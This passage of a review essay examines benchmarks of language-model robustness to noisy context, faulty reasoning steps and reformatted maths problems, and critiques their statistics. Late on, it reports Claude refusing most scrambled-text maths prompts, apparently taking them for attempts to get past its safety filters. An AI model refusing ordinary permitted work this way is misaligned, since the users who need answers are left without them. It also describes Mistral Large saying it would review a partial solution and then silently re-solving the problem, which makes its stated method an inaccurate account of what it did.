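The more closely a distractor resembled the question, the more the models wrote and the less accurate they were. Longer distractors did not lead to longer answers. These results suggest that the models use the extra words to check material that looks relevant.

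### A reward for finding the useful passage

Instructions in the prompt helped little, and supervised fine-tuning usually made the scores worse. Reinforcement learning worked better. Lee and colleagues built a training set in which a question may come with a distractor, a hint, both or neither. A hint gives background without the answer. For a problem about lines tangent to a parabola, the hint is that a tangent meets the curve at exactly one point.

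A model that ignores the hint and guesses well earns the same reward for a correct answer as one that uses the hint. Lee and colleagues therefore added a second reward, the Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE). During its reasoning, the model copies or paraphrases the helpful material into a marked section. A second model gives a reward of 1 if that section matches the hint and 0 if it doesn't. The table shows the resulting scores with hard negatives.

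| Model | Before training | Reward for the answer only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

The second reward added about two points for each model. For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from ordinary reinforcement learning. Scores on clean questions rose too, so some of the gain is general improvement and not resistance to noise.

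The paper also reports a much larger gain for Qwen3-4B with unrelated documents, from 35.7 to 55.5. The 55.5 average doesn't match the 11 scores printed beside it, whose harmonic mean is 44.6. A mean of 44.6 is still clearly better than the 38.1 the model reached with the answer reward alone.

NoisyBench's distractors are more extreme than most noise in real use. A search engine wouldn't return an article on religion in Thailand for a question about quantum states, as in one of the printed examples, and few users move from an Indonesian short story to a recipe translation and then to a question about a lawyer. The hard negatives from the retrieval datasets are closer to what a search returns, but those that Gemini wrote are more like an attack because they were meant to confuse.

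### Noise of form and the robustness rate

The noise in NoisyBench consists entirely of extra statements that the model should ignore. A retrieved passage can also be noisy because it presents the right facts in an unexpected form. *Quantifying and Improving the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Against Spurious Features* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tests this second kind of noise, changing only the passage. A later section covers reformatted questions.

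They paired 1,000 questions with passages from Wikipedia and altered the passages in five respects:

- style, by simplifying the language or making it more academic
- source, by having a language model paraphrase the text
- order, by rearranging the sentences
- format, by presenting the text as HTML, JSON, YAML or Markdown
- metadata, by adding a date or a link to the supposed source.

A language model then checked that the old and new passages implied each other. A simpler program checked that any correct answer in the original passage still appeared word for word in the new one.

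Most tests would now compare accuracy before and after the change. Yang and colleagues compare individual answers instead. Write *Y* = 1 for a correct answer and *Y* = 0 for a wrong one, with *yᵢ* for the answer to question *i* before the change and *ŷᵢ* for the answer after it. The robustness rate is the share of the *N* questions on which correctness stays the same:

$$RR = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[Y(y_i) = Y(\hat{y}_i)\right]$$

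The win rate *WR* is the share that go from wrong to right, and the lose rate *LR* is the share that go from right to wrong. The two measures are therefore related as follows:

$$\text{change in accuracy} = WR - LR, \qquad 1 - RR = WR + LR$$

If wins and losses are about equal, accuracy stays almost the same however many answers change. This happened when Mistral-7B, a small open model, read simplified passages. The counts below come from the published percentages for 7,766 pairs of prompts. In every pair, the passage contained the answer and the model could also have answered from memory.

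| | Right with simplified passage | Wrong with simplified passage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right with original passage | 5,102 | 569 | 5,671 |
| Wrong with original passage | 596 | 1,499 | 2,095 |
| Total | 5,698 | 2,068 | 7,766 |

Average accuracy barely changed with the change of style, going from 73.0% to 73.4%. But 1,165 answers (15%) switched between right and wrong, which gives a robustness rate of 85%. Of these, 569 went from right to wrong only because of how the passage was worded.

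The robustness rate counts a model as robust even when it is wrong both times, including when it gives two different wrong answers. When the passage lacked the answer and Mistral-7B couldn't supply it either, the model's robustness rate was about 99%. Yang and colleagues therefore concentrate on passages that contain the answer.

### GPT-4o and the Twitter label

To test more models, Yang and colleagues made a smaller benchmark, SIG_Wiki, with 100 pairs for each change. They say these are pairs on which the answers of both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had switched between right and wrong. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had a robustness rate of 89% when the source was made to look like Twitter.

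Eleven of the 100 answers changed, but with so few pairs, the true rate could easily be five points higher or lower. The passage kept its Wikipedia wording and gained only an invented Twitter link in a hidden tag, whereas a real tweet on the subject would differ in length, tone and probably reliability. The changed answers do not show that GPT-4o did worse, because some may have improved. In the full dataset, the Twitter label raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 65.0% to 66.1%.

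The metadata pairs are also puzzling. Llama-3.1-8B scored between 10% and 24% on the other four kinds of change, as expected on pairs chosen because it had failed on them, but it scored 94% on metadata. Either Yang and colleagues chose the metadata pairs differently, or most of the original switches did not recur on a second run.

Chance matters here because a model can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. If it is right with probability *p* each time, independently, its expected robustness rate is

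$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

even when nothing changes. For *p* = 0.9, this is only 82%. Yang and colleagues used a setting that keeps such variation low, but they don't report how often an unaltered prompt gave a different result. This weakens one of their more interesting comparisons. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had robustness rates of 83% to 88%, while DeepSeek-V3, the model from which its developer made it, had 94% to 97%. R1 may be more sensitive to form, or its long chains of thought may simply vary more from run to run.

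The format changes are realistic because web pages do arrive as HTML or JSON, but passages with their sentences in reverse order are not. Yang and colleagues also built a version with pages from Bing and pairs chosen at random. The two small models scored between 87.5% and 99% on this version, which is probably a better guide to ordinary use than SIG_Wiki's selected cases.

### Noise from users and tools

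Noise has more chances to cause errors in an agent, because a bad result at one step can affect all the later ones. When Lee and colleagues gave their models tools such as a retriever and a calculator, scores rose on clean questions, but under noise the models scored lower with tools than without them.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that created DecodingTrust, study this problem in more detail in *AgentNoiseBench*. They derived five types of user noise and five types of tool noise from logs of real exchanges between users and agents. Users give vague or contradictory instructions, add irrelevant details, drift off the subject, or probe the limits of what the agent knows. Tools fail to respond, or return results that are incomplete, wrong, misleading or padded.

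Wang and colleagues added user noise and tool noise to two benchmarks of customer-service tasks, τ²-bench and VitaBench, and tool noise alone to a set of search questions. The 24 models lost 20.8% of their accuracy on average. Tool noise did more harm than user noise, and tool failures did the most. The researchers explain that a model can often work out what a badly phrased request means, but cannot work out a fact that only the tool could supply, such as whether a flight has seats left.

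They also conclude that reasoning ability doesn't make models robust and that reasoning models are less robust in most settings, but their published accuracies don't match this conclusion. The table shows the average share of accuracy that each group lost.

| Benchmark and noise | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, tools | 38% | 31% |
| τ²-bench, users | 13% | 10% |
| VitaBench, tools | 26% | 21% |
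| VitaBench, users | 21% | 17% |
| Search questions, tools | 18% | 22% |

Reasoning models lost more accuracy than non-reasoning models only on the search questions. The groups contain different models, but the pattern also appears within a single model. With tool noise on τ²-bench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 32% of its accuracy with reasoning switched off and 22% with it on.

Wang and colleagues also read the models' reasoning and report that reasoning models often mistake noise for an important clue and build a logical-looking argument around it. They suggest that this happens because developers train such models on carefully cleaned data. In the BBQ example about the two parents, the model similarly searched the added stories one by one for evidence of obedience. In their discussion, Wang and colleagues don't report how often this happens, or how often a chain of thought helps a model notice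 and discard the noise. The accuracies suggest that on the service tasks a chain of thought helps at least as often as it hurts.

Some of the results for individual noise types need checking. In the airline tasks, each of the 16 models listed has exactly the same score when users probe the agent's limits as it has without noise, which is hard to explain if the noise was actually added. In the food-delivery tasks, o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, improved from 39% to 56% when users added irrelevant details, so the measured effects of single noise types may be partly due to chance.

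AgentNoiseBench takes its types of noise from logs, which makes them more realistic than NoisyBench's random documents, but a language model wrote the noise itself. Wang and colleagues kept revising that model's instructions to lower o3's score as far as possible while leaving the tasks solvable. The revisions did not single out o3, which lost less to tool noise on τ²-bench than any other model, but they probably made the noise harder than ordinary noise for every model. The 20.8% is therefore not an estimate of what agents lose in daily service. Replaying a random sample of the logged failures at the rate they occurred would give a better estimate.

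## NoRa: wrong and irrelevant steps in worked examples

In NoisyBench, the unhelpful text surrounds the question. Noise can also appear in the rationales of solved problems that a user includes in the prompt to show the model which method to use.

Addition in base 9 is a convenient example because the method is simple but unfamiliar. Base 9 has the digits 0 to 8, so any column that reaches nine carries one. Suppose the solved problem is 86 + 57. The rationale first adds the right-hand digits in base 10, 6 + 7 = 13. Since 13 is 9 + 4, the right-hand digit of the answer is 4, with 1 to carry. The next column is 8 + 5 + 1 = 14, or 9 + 5, which gives 5 and another 1 to carry, so the answer is 154. After three such examples, the model has to add, say, 62 and 58, and the right answer is 131.

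*Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024) inserts extra steps into such rationales. In one example, "13 + 8 = 21" follows the first addition and "5 + 9 = 14" follows the second column. The question, the original steps and the answer stay the same, and no later step uses the new sums. But a model that treats them as part of the method can go wrong. On 62 + 58, it would add 2 and 8 to get 10, then add another 8 to get 18. If it continued from 18 instead of 10, it would write 0 as the right-hand digit instead of 1.

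An inserted step is irrelevant if it is true but doesn't help solve the problem, such as a list of Earth's five oceans after a step that gives the digit 5. It is inaccurate if it is relevant to the problem but false. This distinction is less clear in the arithmetic examples. For instance, 13 + 8 = 21 is false in base 9 but true in base 10, and the clean rationale also adds its columns in base 10. Other tasks have clearer errors, such as the claim that an aunt's mother is also an aunt.

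### The questions and the amount of noise

For a rationale with *k* steps and a noise ratio ε, the expected number of inserted steps is

$$\left\lfloor \varepsilon k + \tfrac{1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

The brackets mean rounding down, so the rule rounds ε*k* to the nearest whole number. A base-9 rationale has eight steps. At ratios of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, ε*k* is 2.4, 4 and 6.4, so the rationale gets 2, 4 and 6 extra steps. The ratio is relative to the original steps, not the whole rationale, so even at 0.8 only 6 of the 14 steps (43%) are noise.

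The resulting dataset, NoRa (short for "noisy rationales"), has 26,391 questions. About half are sums in base 9 or base 11. Another 8,102 involve translating commands into action codes. For example, "turn around right" becomes four right turns. Some of these commands need longer translations than any in the examples. The remaining 4,996 questions are about family relations, such as who an aunt's sister's mother is.

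Zhou and colleagues ran their main tests on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, so the scores are now of historical interest. They used 300 questions for each task, with three worked examples in the prompt, and ran each question five times. The table shows accuracy at the highest noise ratio.

| Task | No examples | Clean rationales | Irrelevant steps | Inaccurate steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-9 addition | 7.2% | 46.4% | 26.6% | 6.0% |
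| Base-11 addition | 5.5% | 23.9% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Commands, same length | 8.8% | 32.7% | 23.0% | 22.7% |
| Commands, longer | 0.0% | 9.2% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Family relations | 40.0% | 45.7% | 41.4% | 28.3% |

With the most inaccurate steps, GPT-3.5 did worse on three of the five tasks than it did with no examples. On base-9 addition, accuracy fell from 11.3% with one noisy example to 5.7% with five, whereas with clean rationales it rose from 24.8% to 50.5%. The model seems to have learned the useless sums as part of the method. Zhou and colleagues also swapped the rationales between questions, so that each one solved the wrong problem. Accuracy on base-9 addition fell only to 34.5%, probably because the swapped rationales still showed the right method.

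A current reasoning model can probably add in base 9 without any examples. If so, it could score well on NoRa by ignoring the worked examples, and its score would be a poor measure of how it handles noise.

### Three ranges for the drop

The paper's ranges for the drop in accuracy differ because they cover different methods and models. All are in percentage points, although they appear in the paper with a percent sign.

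| What the range covers | Irrelevant steps | Inaccurate steps | Source of the largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 1.4 to 19.8 | 2.2 to 40.4 | Base 9, from 46.4% to 6.0% |
| GPT-3.5, alone or with a method meant to improve robustness | 0.2 to 25.3 | 0.1 to 54.0 | Base 9 with voting, from 61.5% to 7.5% |
| Several models | 0.4 to 19.8 | 2.0 to 66.8 | Base 9 with Gemini-Pro, from 88.0% to 21.2% |

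The systems that started with the highest accuracy lost the most points. Voting lost more points than GPT-3.5 alone but still finished slightly ahead, at 7.5% against 6.0%. Gemini-Pro, a Google model from January 2024, lost 66.8 points at the middle noise level, where GPT-3.5 lost 36.3. Both lost a little over three quarters of their starting accuracy. Llama-2-70B lost at most 2.2 points, but its accuracy on base-9 addition started at only 4.9%.

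### Why self-correction and voting helped little

In self-correction, the model reviews and revises its own answer. It gets no feedback on which step was wrong, so it can also change a correct answer. On base-9 addition with clean examples, self-correction lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46.4% to 24.3%. When the examples contained the most inaccurate steps, self-correction doubled the accuracy, but only to 12.3%.

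Other methods try to clean the prompt, including one that hides parts of it and asks the model to fill them in. In one published example, this method left the useless sum 9 + 8 = 17 in place and changed a correct remainder from 5 to 8, even though the final answer still contained the 5. It worked well on family relations, raising accuracy from 28.3% to 53.7% when the examples had the most inaccurate steps. On the longer commands, it scored close to zero even with clean examples.

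Voting, also called self-consistency, has the model answer the same prompt several times with some randomness and takes the most common answer. This helps when the correct answer turns up more often than any single wrong one. With clean base-9 examples, it raised accuracy from 46.4% to 61.5%. But all the answers come from the same prompt, so noisy examples can push them towards the same mistakes. When only 6% of the answers are correct, the correct one is seldom the most common.

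Even the gain from voting on clean examples may not reflect better reasoning. GPT-3.5 reached 61.0% without voting when Zhou and colleagues turned the randomness off, so voting may have mainly removed errors that the randomness introduced.

### A repair that needs one clean example

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model needs outside help, and they propose a method that requires one worked example with a clean rationale. It has four steps:

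1. The model receives the clean example and one noisy example. The prompt says that the second explanation is "distracted" but its answer is correct, and asks for a correct explanation modelled on the first. The model does this five times for each noisy example.
2. A program discards any rewritten example whose answer has changed, then picks two of the remaining versions at random.
3. The rewritten examples form two different prompts, each of which also includes the clean example. The model answers the test question five times in total.
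4. The most common answer wins.

With three noisy examples, this takes 15 rewrites and five answers, though a user could reuse the rewrites for later questions. The check in the second step misses any error that leaves the answer unchanged.

Across all tasks and noise levels, the method raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by 17.8 points on average. But the method used a clean example, while self-correction and voting had none, so comparing them doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the method itself and how much from the example. The base-9 results at the highest level of inaccurate noise help separate the two.

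| What GPT-3.5 received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Three noisy examples | 6.0% |
| No examples | 7.2% |
| Three noisy examples, with voting | 7.5% |
| One clean example and nothing else | 24.8% |
| One clean example and three noisy ones | 30.7% |
| The four-step repair | 48.4% |

A user with one clean example could discard the noisy ones and score 24.8%, more than three times what voting achieves, so the clean example helps a lot by itself. The repair still adds 17.7 points compared with using the same four examples without rewriting.

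Voting may account for some of those points, but probably not most. At the middle noise level, voting on the noisy examples gave 15.3%. When Zhou and colleagues used the clean example only for rewriting and left it out of the final prompts, the repair still reached 49.7%. Both used voting, so the difference must come mainly from the rewritten rationales.

Some of the rival methods were given more information than the repair. One used the true answer to the test question to decide when to stop correcting, which nobody could do in practice. The repair still beat that method in 20 of 30 comparisons.

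The base-9 task also suits the repair unusually well. Every sum takes the same eight steps, so one clean rationale is almost a template for the others, which it would not be for a set of unrelated problems. The user must also know which example is clean, and the model must be good enough to do the rewriting. When Mixtral-8x7B, a weaker open model, used the repair on base-9 addition with irrelevant steps, its score fell from 16.3% to 8.7%.

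### Errors in a model's own chain of thought

Reasoning models write a chain of thought without needing worked examples, so a wrong step may come from the model itself. They are better at finding errors than earlier models. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave models faulty solutions and asked for the first wrong step. On arithmetic, GPT-4 found it in 44.0% of cases and OpenAI's o3 in 91.0%. On a word-sorting task, o3 found it in only 64.3%.

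Their main experiment tests whether a model recovers when an error appears in its own reasoning. They collected correct chains of thought from nine open reasoning models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters. They cut each chain after about 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of its length, altered it at that point, and had the same model continue it eight times. The main measure counts a success if at least five of the eight answers are right. They used 600 problems from mathematics competitions, 231 from science and 326 from logic, all of which every model had already solved.

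Two of the seven alterations should be harmless: a correct step written by another model, and a paraphrase of the whole chain up to the cut. Two add plain noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three are meant to mislead, with a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, or the opening of a chain of thought on another subject.

Most models recovered from nearly all of these wrong steps. On the logic problems, QwQ-32B, an open model from Alibaba, gave the right answer 99.8% of the time after one wrong step and 99.1% of the time after five wrong steps with a paragraph of its own reasoning between them. The accuracy of a model with 7 billion parameters fell from 94.2% to 84.9%, and that of the smallest model fell from 63.4% to 45.6%.

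The small model's failures may not all be due to the inserted errors. It had solved each problem once, perhaps with some luck, and these results include no run in which it continued an unaltered chain. Another language model wrote the wrong steps, and at least one of them is actually correct. In that problem, placing a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number 12 less than nine times the original, and the supposedly wrong step just restates this condition. If many of the other supposedly wrong steps are also correct, the recovery rates are too high.

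Recovery also takes extra text. The table shows how much longer the chain became, not counting the inserted material.

| Alteration | Median of the nine models | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Correct step from another model | +6% | 0 to +404% |
| Wrong step | +16% | +9 to +390% |
| Random characters | +18% | +6 to +502% |
| Invented fact | +20% | +11 to +392% |
| Opening of an unrelated chain | +35% | +21 to +441% |
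| Wikipedia paragraph | +158% | +53 to +665% |
| Paraphrase | −37% | −62 to +331% |

Phi-4-reasoning-plus skews the upper end of most ranges. Its reasoning chains became about five times as long even after a correct step, so an error can't be the main reason for the increase. For most models, a wrong step added little to the length of the chain, while a paragraph of irrelevant text more than doubled it.

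Von Recum and colleagues attribute recovery largely to expressions of doubt, such as "wait" or "let me check". A classifier detected doubt in 15.3% of sentences in unaltered chains. The share rose sharply after most alterations and returned to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing cut the share to about 7% and led to the most consistent loss of accuracy. But in a check using GPT-5.1, 7% of the paraphrased mathematics chains were not equivalent to the originals, so some of the loss may come from changes in content.

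They also tested the effect of doubt directly by adding the word "Wait" after each alteration. This raised the success rate on logic problems by 20.5 points when the alteration was an unrelated chain near the start. After a wrong step, it added less than one point at every position. Most models already recovered from wrong steps, which left little room for improvement, but the result only weakly supports the idea that doubt causes those recoveries.

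### Errors in a solution the model has to finish

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, tested 13 models, including commercial ones, by giving them the beginning of a solution to finish. The model had not written this beginning, which came from the reference solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They used 100 problems for each of five alterations:

- a sum with a wrong result
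- a change of units, such as 9,600 seconds for 160 minutes
- a false equation attributed to the author of the problem
- missing steps, with the solution jumping to "Therefore, the answer is"
- extra steps that are unnecessary.

The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a correct beginning.

| Model | Wrong sum | Units | False claim | Missing steps | Extra steps |
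|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | −58 | −33 | −7 | −15 | −6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −56 | −11 | −7 | 0 | +2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −25 | −20 | +2 | 0 | −4 |
| GPT 5.2 | −7 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +1 | −2 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Mean of all 13 | −18.0 | −8.6 | −2.8 | −2.2 | −0.4 |

With only 100 problems, differences of a few points may be due to chance, but the large losses are clear and occurred mostly in small models. Extra steps did almost no harm, unlike the irrelevant steps in NoRa. The models are newer and the problems easier than in NoRa, and the extra steps are part of the solution to the model's current problem, so they don't teach it a faulty method for a new one.

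The losses from changed units partly reflect the scoring. Many questions ask only how long something will take, so 9,600 seconds is as correct as 160 minutes. Aravindan and Kejriwal therefore advise caution. In one of their examples, though, the question asked for minutes and GPT-4o-mini still answered 9,600.

### Recovering from an error or ignoring it

A model can reach a right answer after a wrong step either by noticing and correcting the error or by ignoring the written steps and solving the problem afresh. In the second case, reading the chain of thought is a poor way to check how the model reached its answer, because the answer doesn't depend on the written steps.

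Three replies printed by Aravindan and Kejriwal show the range of behaviour. GPT-4o-mini received a solution with the error 42 + 14 = 54 and used it, halving 54 to answer 27 instead of 28. Gemini 3 Flash received 40 − 7 = 89 and recovered, labelling it a typo and continuing with 33. Mistral Large received the same error and wrote that it would review the partial solution for mistakes. It then solved the whole problem from the beginning and reached the right total without mentioning the 89. It may have found the error and silently corrected it, or just started again.

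The amount of added text roughly indicates what the models in the other study did. If a model discarded its chain at the cut and wrote a new one of the original length, the total would grow by 10% for a cut at 10% and by 90% for a cut at 90%, with an average of 50% over the five positions. After a wrong step, the median increase was only 16%, which suggests that most models kept much of their earlier work. This isn't conclusive, because a second attempt may be shorter than the first, and a chain cut at 90% may already contain the answer.

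A better test would compare three conditions: no steps, correct steps, and steps with an error. The accuracies below are invented.

| Behaviour | No steps | Correct steps | Steps with an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the steps | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Uses the steps and corrects errors | 60% | 90% | 88% |
| Uses the steps and repeats errors | 60% | 90% | 45% |

In a test with only the last two columns, the model that ignores the steps would appear the most robust, even though correct steps don't help it. The comparison also needs problems that the model often fails without help. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, and most of the larger models in the other study scored 96% or more with a correct beginning. NoRa includes all three conditions, at least for worked examples. GPT-3.5's scores of 7.2%, 46.4% and 6.0% on base-9 addition match the third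 pattern, since the model relied on the written steps and could not tell good ones from bad.

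## The Robust Reasoning Benchmark: the same mathematics problem in an unfamiliar form

A faulty step in a worked example gives a model bad information. A tester can instead keep all the information correct and change only how the question looks. Someone who can work out the cost of 6 pens at 40 cents each can do the same for 7 pencils at 30 cents each, even if the question is written backwards, after reversing the text. If a model's accuracy falls after such a change, it may have learned to recognise certain questions instead of learning the method. This inference holds only if the change kept the mathematics the same and the model could read the new text.

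### GSM-Symbolic: new names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 school problems from GSM8K into templates, with blanks for the names and numbers, and with rules to keep the answers sensible. The researchers filled in each template 50 times to make 50 test sets of 100 questions, and ran 25 models on them.

They also made versions that change more than names and numbers. One adds two clauses that affect the answer, such as a discount on phone bills over $10. Another adds an irrelevant remark. In one such question, Oliver picks 190 kiwis over three days, and five of them are "a bit smaller than average". Two of the models subtracted the five and answered 185.

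| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two extra clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

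These models date from 2024, so their results are poor evidence about the models of 2026. The LessWrong post *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* notes that people still often cite the results.

Most models scored a few points lower with new names and numbers, and new numbers lowered scores more than new names did. o1-mini and Llama3-8b-instruct scored slightly higher, although the paper claims that every model did worse. The extra clauses make the problems harder, so a lower score on those problems doesn't show a lack of robustness.

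The irrelevant remarks caused by far the largest losses for the strongest models. The paper's figure of "up to 65%" is in percentage points. Phi-3-mini scored 83.7% on the full GSM8K and 18.0% with the remarks, a relative loss of 78%. But some of the remarks are misleading. One question, about how much Liam should pay now, includes the remark "assuming that due to inflation, prices were 10% cheaper last year". The word "assuming" makes the 10% seem relevant, and o1-preview subtracted it.

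Mirzadeh and colleagues suspect that the models copy reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically. They also suggest that some of the original questions were in that data, which would explain why new versions are harder.

### Whether the differences exceed chance

In ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (2025), Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov object to the statistics. Mirzadeh and colleagues had compared the 50 new scores with the original score as if the original were exact. For Gemma2-9b-it, the published averages give

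$$t = \frac{87.0 - 79.1}{2.99/\sqrt{50}} \approx 18.7$$

where 2.99 is the standard deviation of the 50 scores. A value above about 2 normally counts as significant, so this looks overwhelming. But the original score comes from only 100 questions and could easily be several points too high or too low. The critics prefer a test that allows for this. With *p* as the overall accuracy on both sets, 0.793, it gives

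$$z = \frac{0.870 - 0.791}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{100} + \frac{1}{5000}\right)}} \approx 1.9$$

which falls just short of significance. This test isn't ideal either, because the 5,000 new questions are versions of the same 100.

The variation between the 50 sets isn't surprising either. If Gemma2-9b-it had a 79.1% chance of answering each question correctly, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points, which is more than the actual 2.99. The same calculation for the other 24 models also gives more variation than the paper reports.

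The direction of the change is harder to dismiss, because Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 21 of the 25 models scored higher on the original questions than they typically did on the new versions. But all the models answered the same 100 originals, so if those were slightly easier than the new versions, nearly every model would show a drop. The new versions do have larger answers on average. Gemma2-9b-it got 98.9% of its individual calculations right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new questions. If a problem takes four calculations and one error makes the answer wrong, that difference alone would account for about two points of the eight-point drop.

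Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who has understood a question will answer it correctly whatever names it uses, so chance should not affect the answer. This is a reasonable standard for perfect reasoning, but a model that falls short of it may still have learned the method and sometimes make mistakes in applying it.

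Changing the numbers in a problem can also change which method works. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang et al., 2025, a different team from TrustGen's) tests models on simple changes, which keep the solution steps, and hard ones, which need a different strategy. On the hard ones, o1-mini's performance fell by 16.49% and that of Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking by 12.9%. Huang et al. suspect that models apply familiar methods without checking whether they still fit. That weakness is different from failing to cope with an unfamiliar form.

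### Thirteen ways to rewrite a problem

Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, avoid these complications by keeping the numbers and the mathematics exactly as they were. They take problems from the AIME competition and rewrite the text by 13 fixed rules, each of which a program can reverse. The rules fall into four groups:

- changes of wording: adding "not not" before numbers and adjectives, swapping words for their opposites, or replacing terms with labels such as "3(p)", with the swaps and labels defined in the prompt
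- mixing in a second problem, alternating with the first by line, by word or by character
- reversing the order of the sentences, of the words, or of the characters in each word
- writing the text into a grid: in a zigzag, around a rectangle, or in a "snake" that runs back and forth across the rows or up and down the columns.

The two snakes show how much the details matter. Take the invented problem "What is 7 times 8?" and use dots for the spaces. The horizontal snake is on the left and the vertical one on the right:

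```
What.i        Wisim?
it.7.s        h..te8
mes.8?        at7.s.
```

The text in the left-hand grid runs right along the first row, left along the second and right along the third. In the other grid, it runs down the first column, up the second, down the third, and so on. The prompt explains the rule in plain English and tells the model to recover the original problem before solving it.

Golikov and colleagues tested five open-weight models and three proprietary ones. The table gives the average drop on problems from AIME 2024 for five of these eight models.

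| Model | Average accuracy drop |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 47% |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B | 55% |

The averages differ between versions of the paper, some of which also use AIME 2025. The worst average, for example, is a point or two lower in other versions, but the pattern is the same.

The paper doesn't define "accuracy drop". The percentages are almost certainly relative, which means that the drop is a share of the model's accuracy on the plain problems:

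$$\text{relative drop} = \frac{\text{acc}_1 - \text{acc}_2}{\text{acc}_1}$$

The reported drops seem to be relative, because the open-weight models lost "up to 100%" on some changes. A model can lose 100 percentage points only if it solved every plain problem on every attempt, but any model that falls to zero has a relative drop of 100%. If a model solves 80% of the plain problems, a relative drop of 55% leaves it at 36%, while a drop of 55 points leaves it at 25%.

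### Refusing, misreading and miscalculating

Golikov and colleagues conclude that the open-weight models' reasoning is overfitted to the standard presentation of problems. But a model has to agree to the task, decode the text and then do the mathematics, and it can fail at any of these stages. If *a* is the share of prompts it attempts, *d* the share of those it decodes correctly and *m* the share of decoded problems it solves, then

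$$\text{score} = a \times d \times m$$

as long as it never solves a problem it has misread. Three invented models, each of which solves 80% of the plain problems, show why the score alone can't settle the cause.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts attempted | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Attempted prompts decoded correctly | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Decoded problems solved | 80% | 80% | 40% |
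| Score | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Score on attempted prompts only | 80% | 40% | 40% |

Only Model C has a problem with its mathematics.

Claude resembles Model A. Golikov and colleagues attribute its drop to refusals, reporting that it refused most prompts that involved manipulating characters. They suggest, only as a hypothesis, that the scrambled text triggered its safety filters because it resembled an attempt to bypass them. This is plausible because attackers do hide harmful requests in codes.

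If Claude refused a share *r* of the prompts, its accuracy on the rest is its overall score divided by 1 − *r*. A relative drop of 41.7% leaves the overall score at 58.3% of the score on plain problems. If Claude refused 30% of the prompts, its accuracy on the rest was 83.3% of its accuracy on plain problems, a drop of about 17%. If it refused 41.7%, its accuracy on the rest did not drop at all.

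That adjusted figure would still overstate Claude's performance relative to other models, because the prompts Claude refused were mostly of the kinds on which other models did worst. A fair comparison would score the other models only on the prompts that Claude attempted, and would report the refusal rate beside the result. Whatever its cause, a refusal is a failure for someone who needs an answer, but it isn't evidence about reasoning. Refusals caused a similar problem for the scores in DecodingTrust.

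The open-weight models probably resemble Model B more than Model C. They handled changes of wording fairly well, since the text stayed readable, but did much worse when the change broke words into characters. Qwen3 and a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model scored 0% on the zigzag and on two problems mixed character by character. A common word such as "What" is often a single token. The horizontal snake leaves many words or large pieces of them intact, while the vertical one breaks up nearly all of them. Gemini scored 98% on the horizontal snake and 65% on the vertical one, and Qwen3 scored 16% and about 1%, although the mathematics was the same in both.

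Some models may also have failed because their answers were cut off. Golikov and colleagues stopped each answer at 32,000 tokens and counted unfinished answers as wrong. Nemotron-7B scored 0% on the rectangle with answers averaging 27,000 tokens, so many of them probably reached the limit. The limit can't explain most of Qwen3's failures on the vertical snake, where its answers averaged only 13,000 tokens.

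An extra step would separate decoding errors from mathematical ones. The tester could ask the model to write out the problem it recovered. The tester would then compare this version with the original and give it back to the model in a new prompt. If the model recovers the problem correctly but solves it only in the new prompt, its difficulty is with decoding and solving in the same answer. If it can't recover the problem at all, its score is very weak evidence of its mathematical ability.

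Decoding is still worth testing, even though few users will send a problem written in a zigzag, because text copied from a two-column page can come out much like two problems mixed line by line. But a model that can run code could decode most scrambled text with a short program like the ones Golikov and colleagues wrote, so a failure without tools may not matter much in an agent.

### Several problems in one prompt

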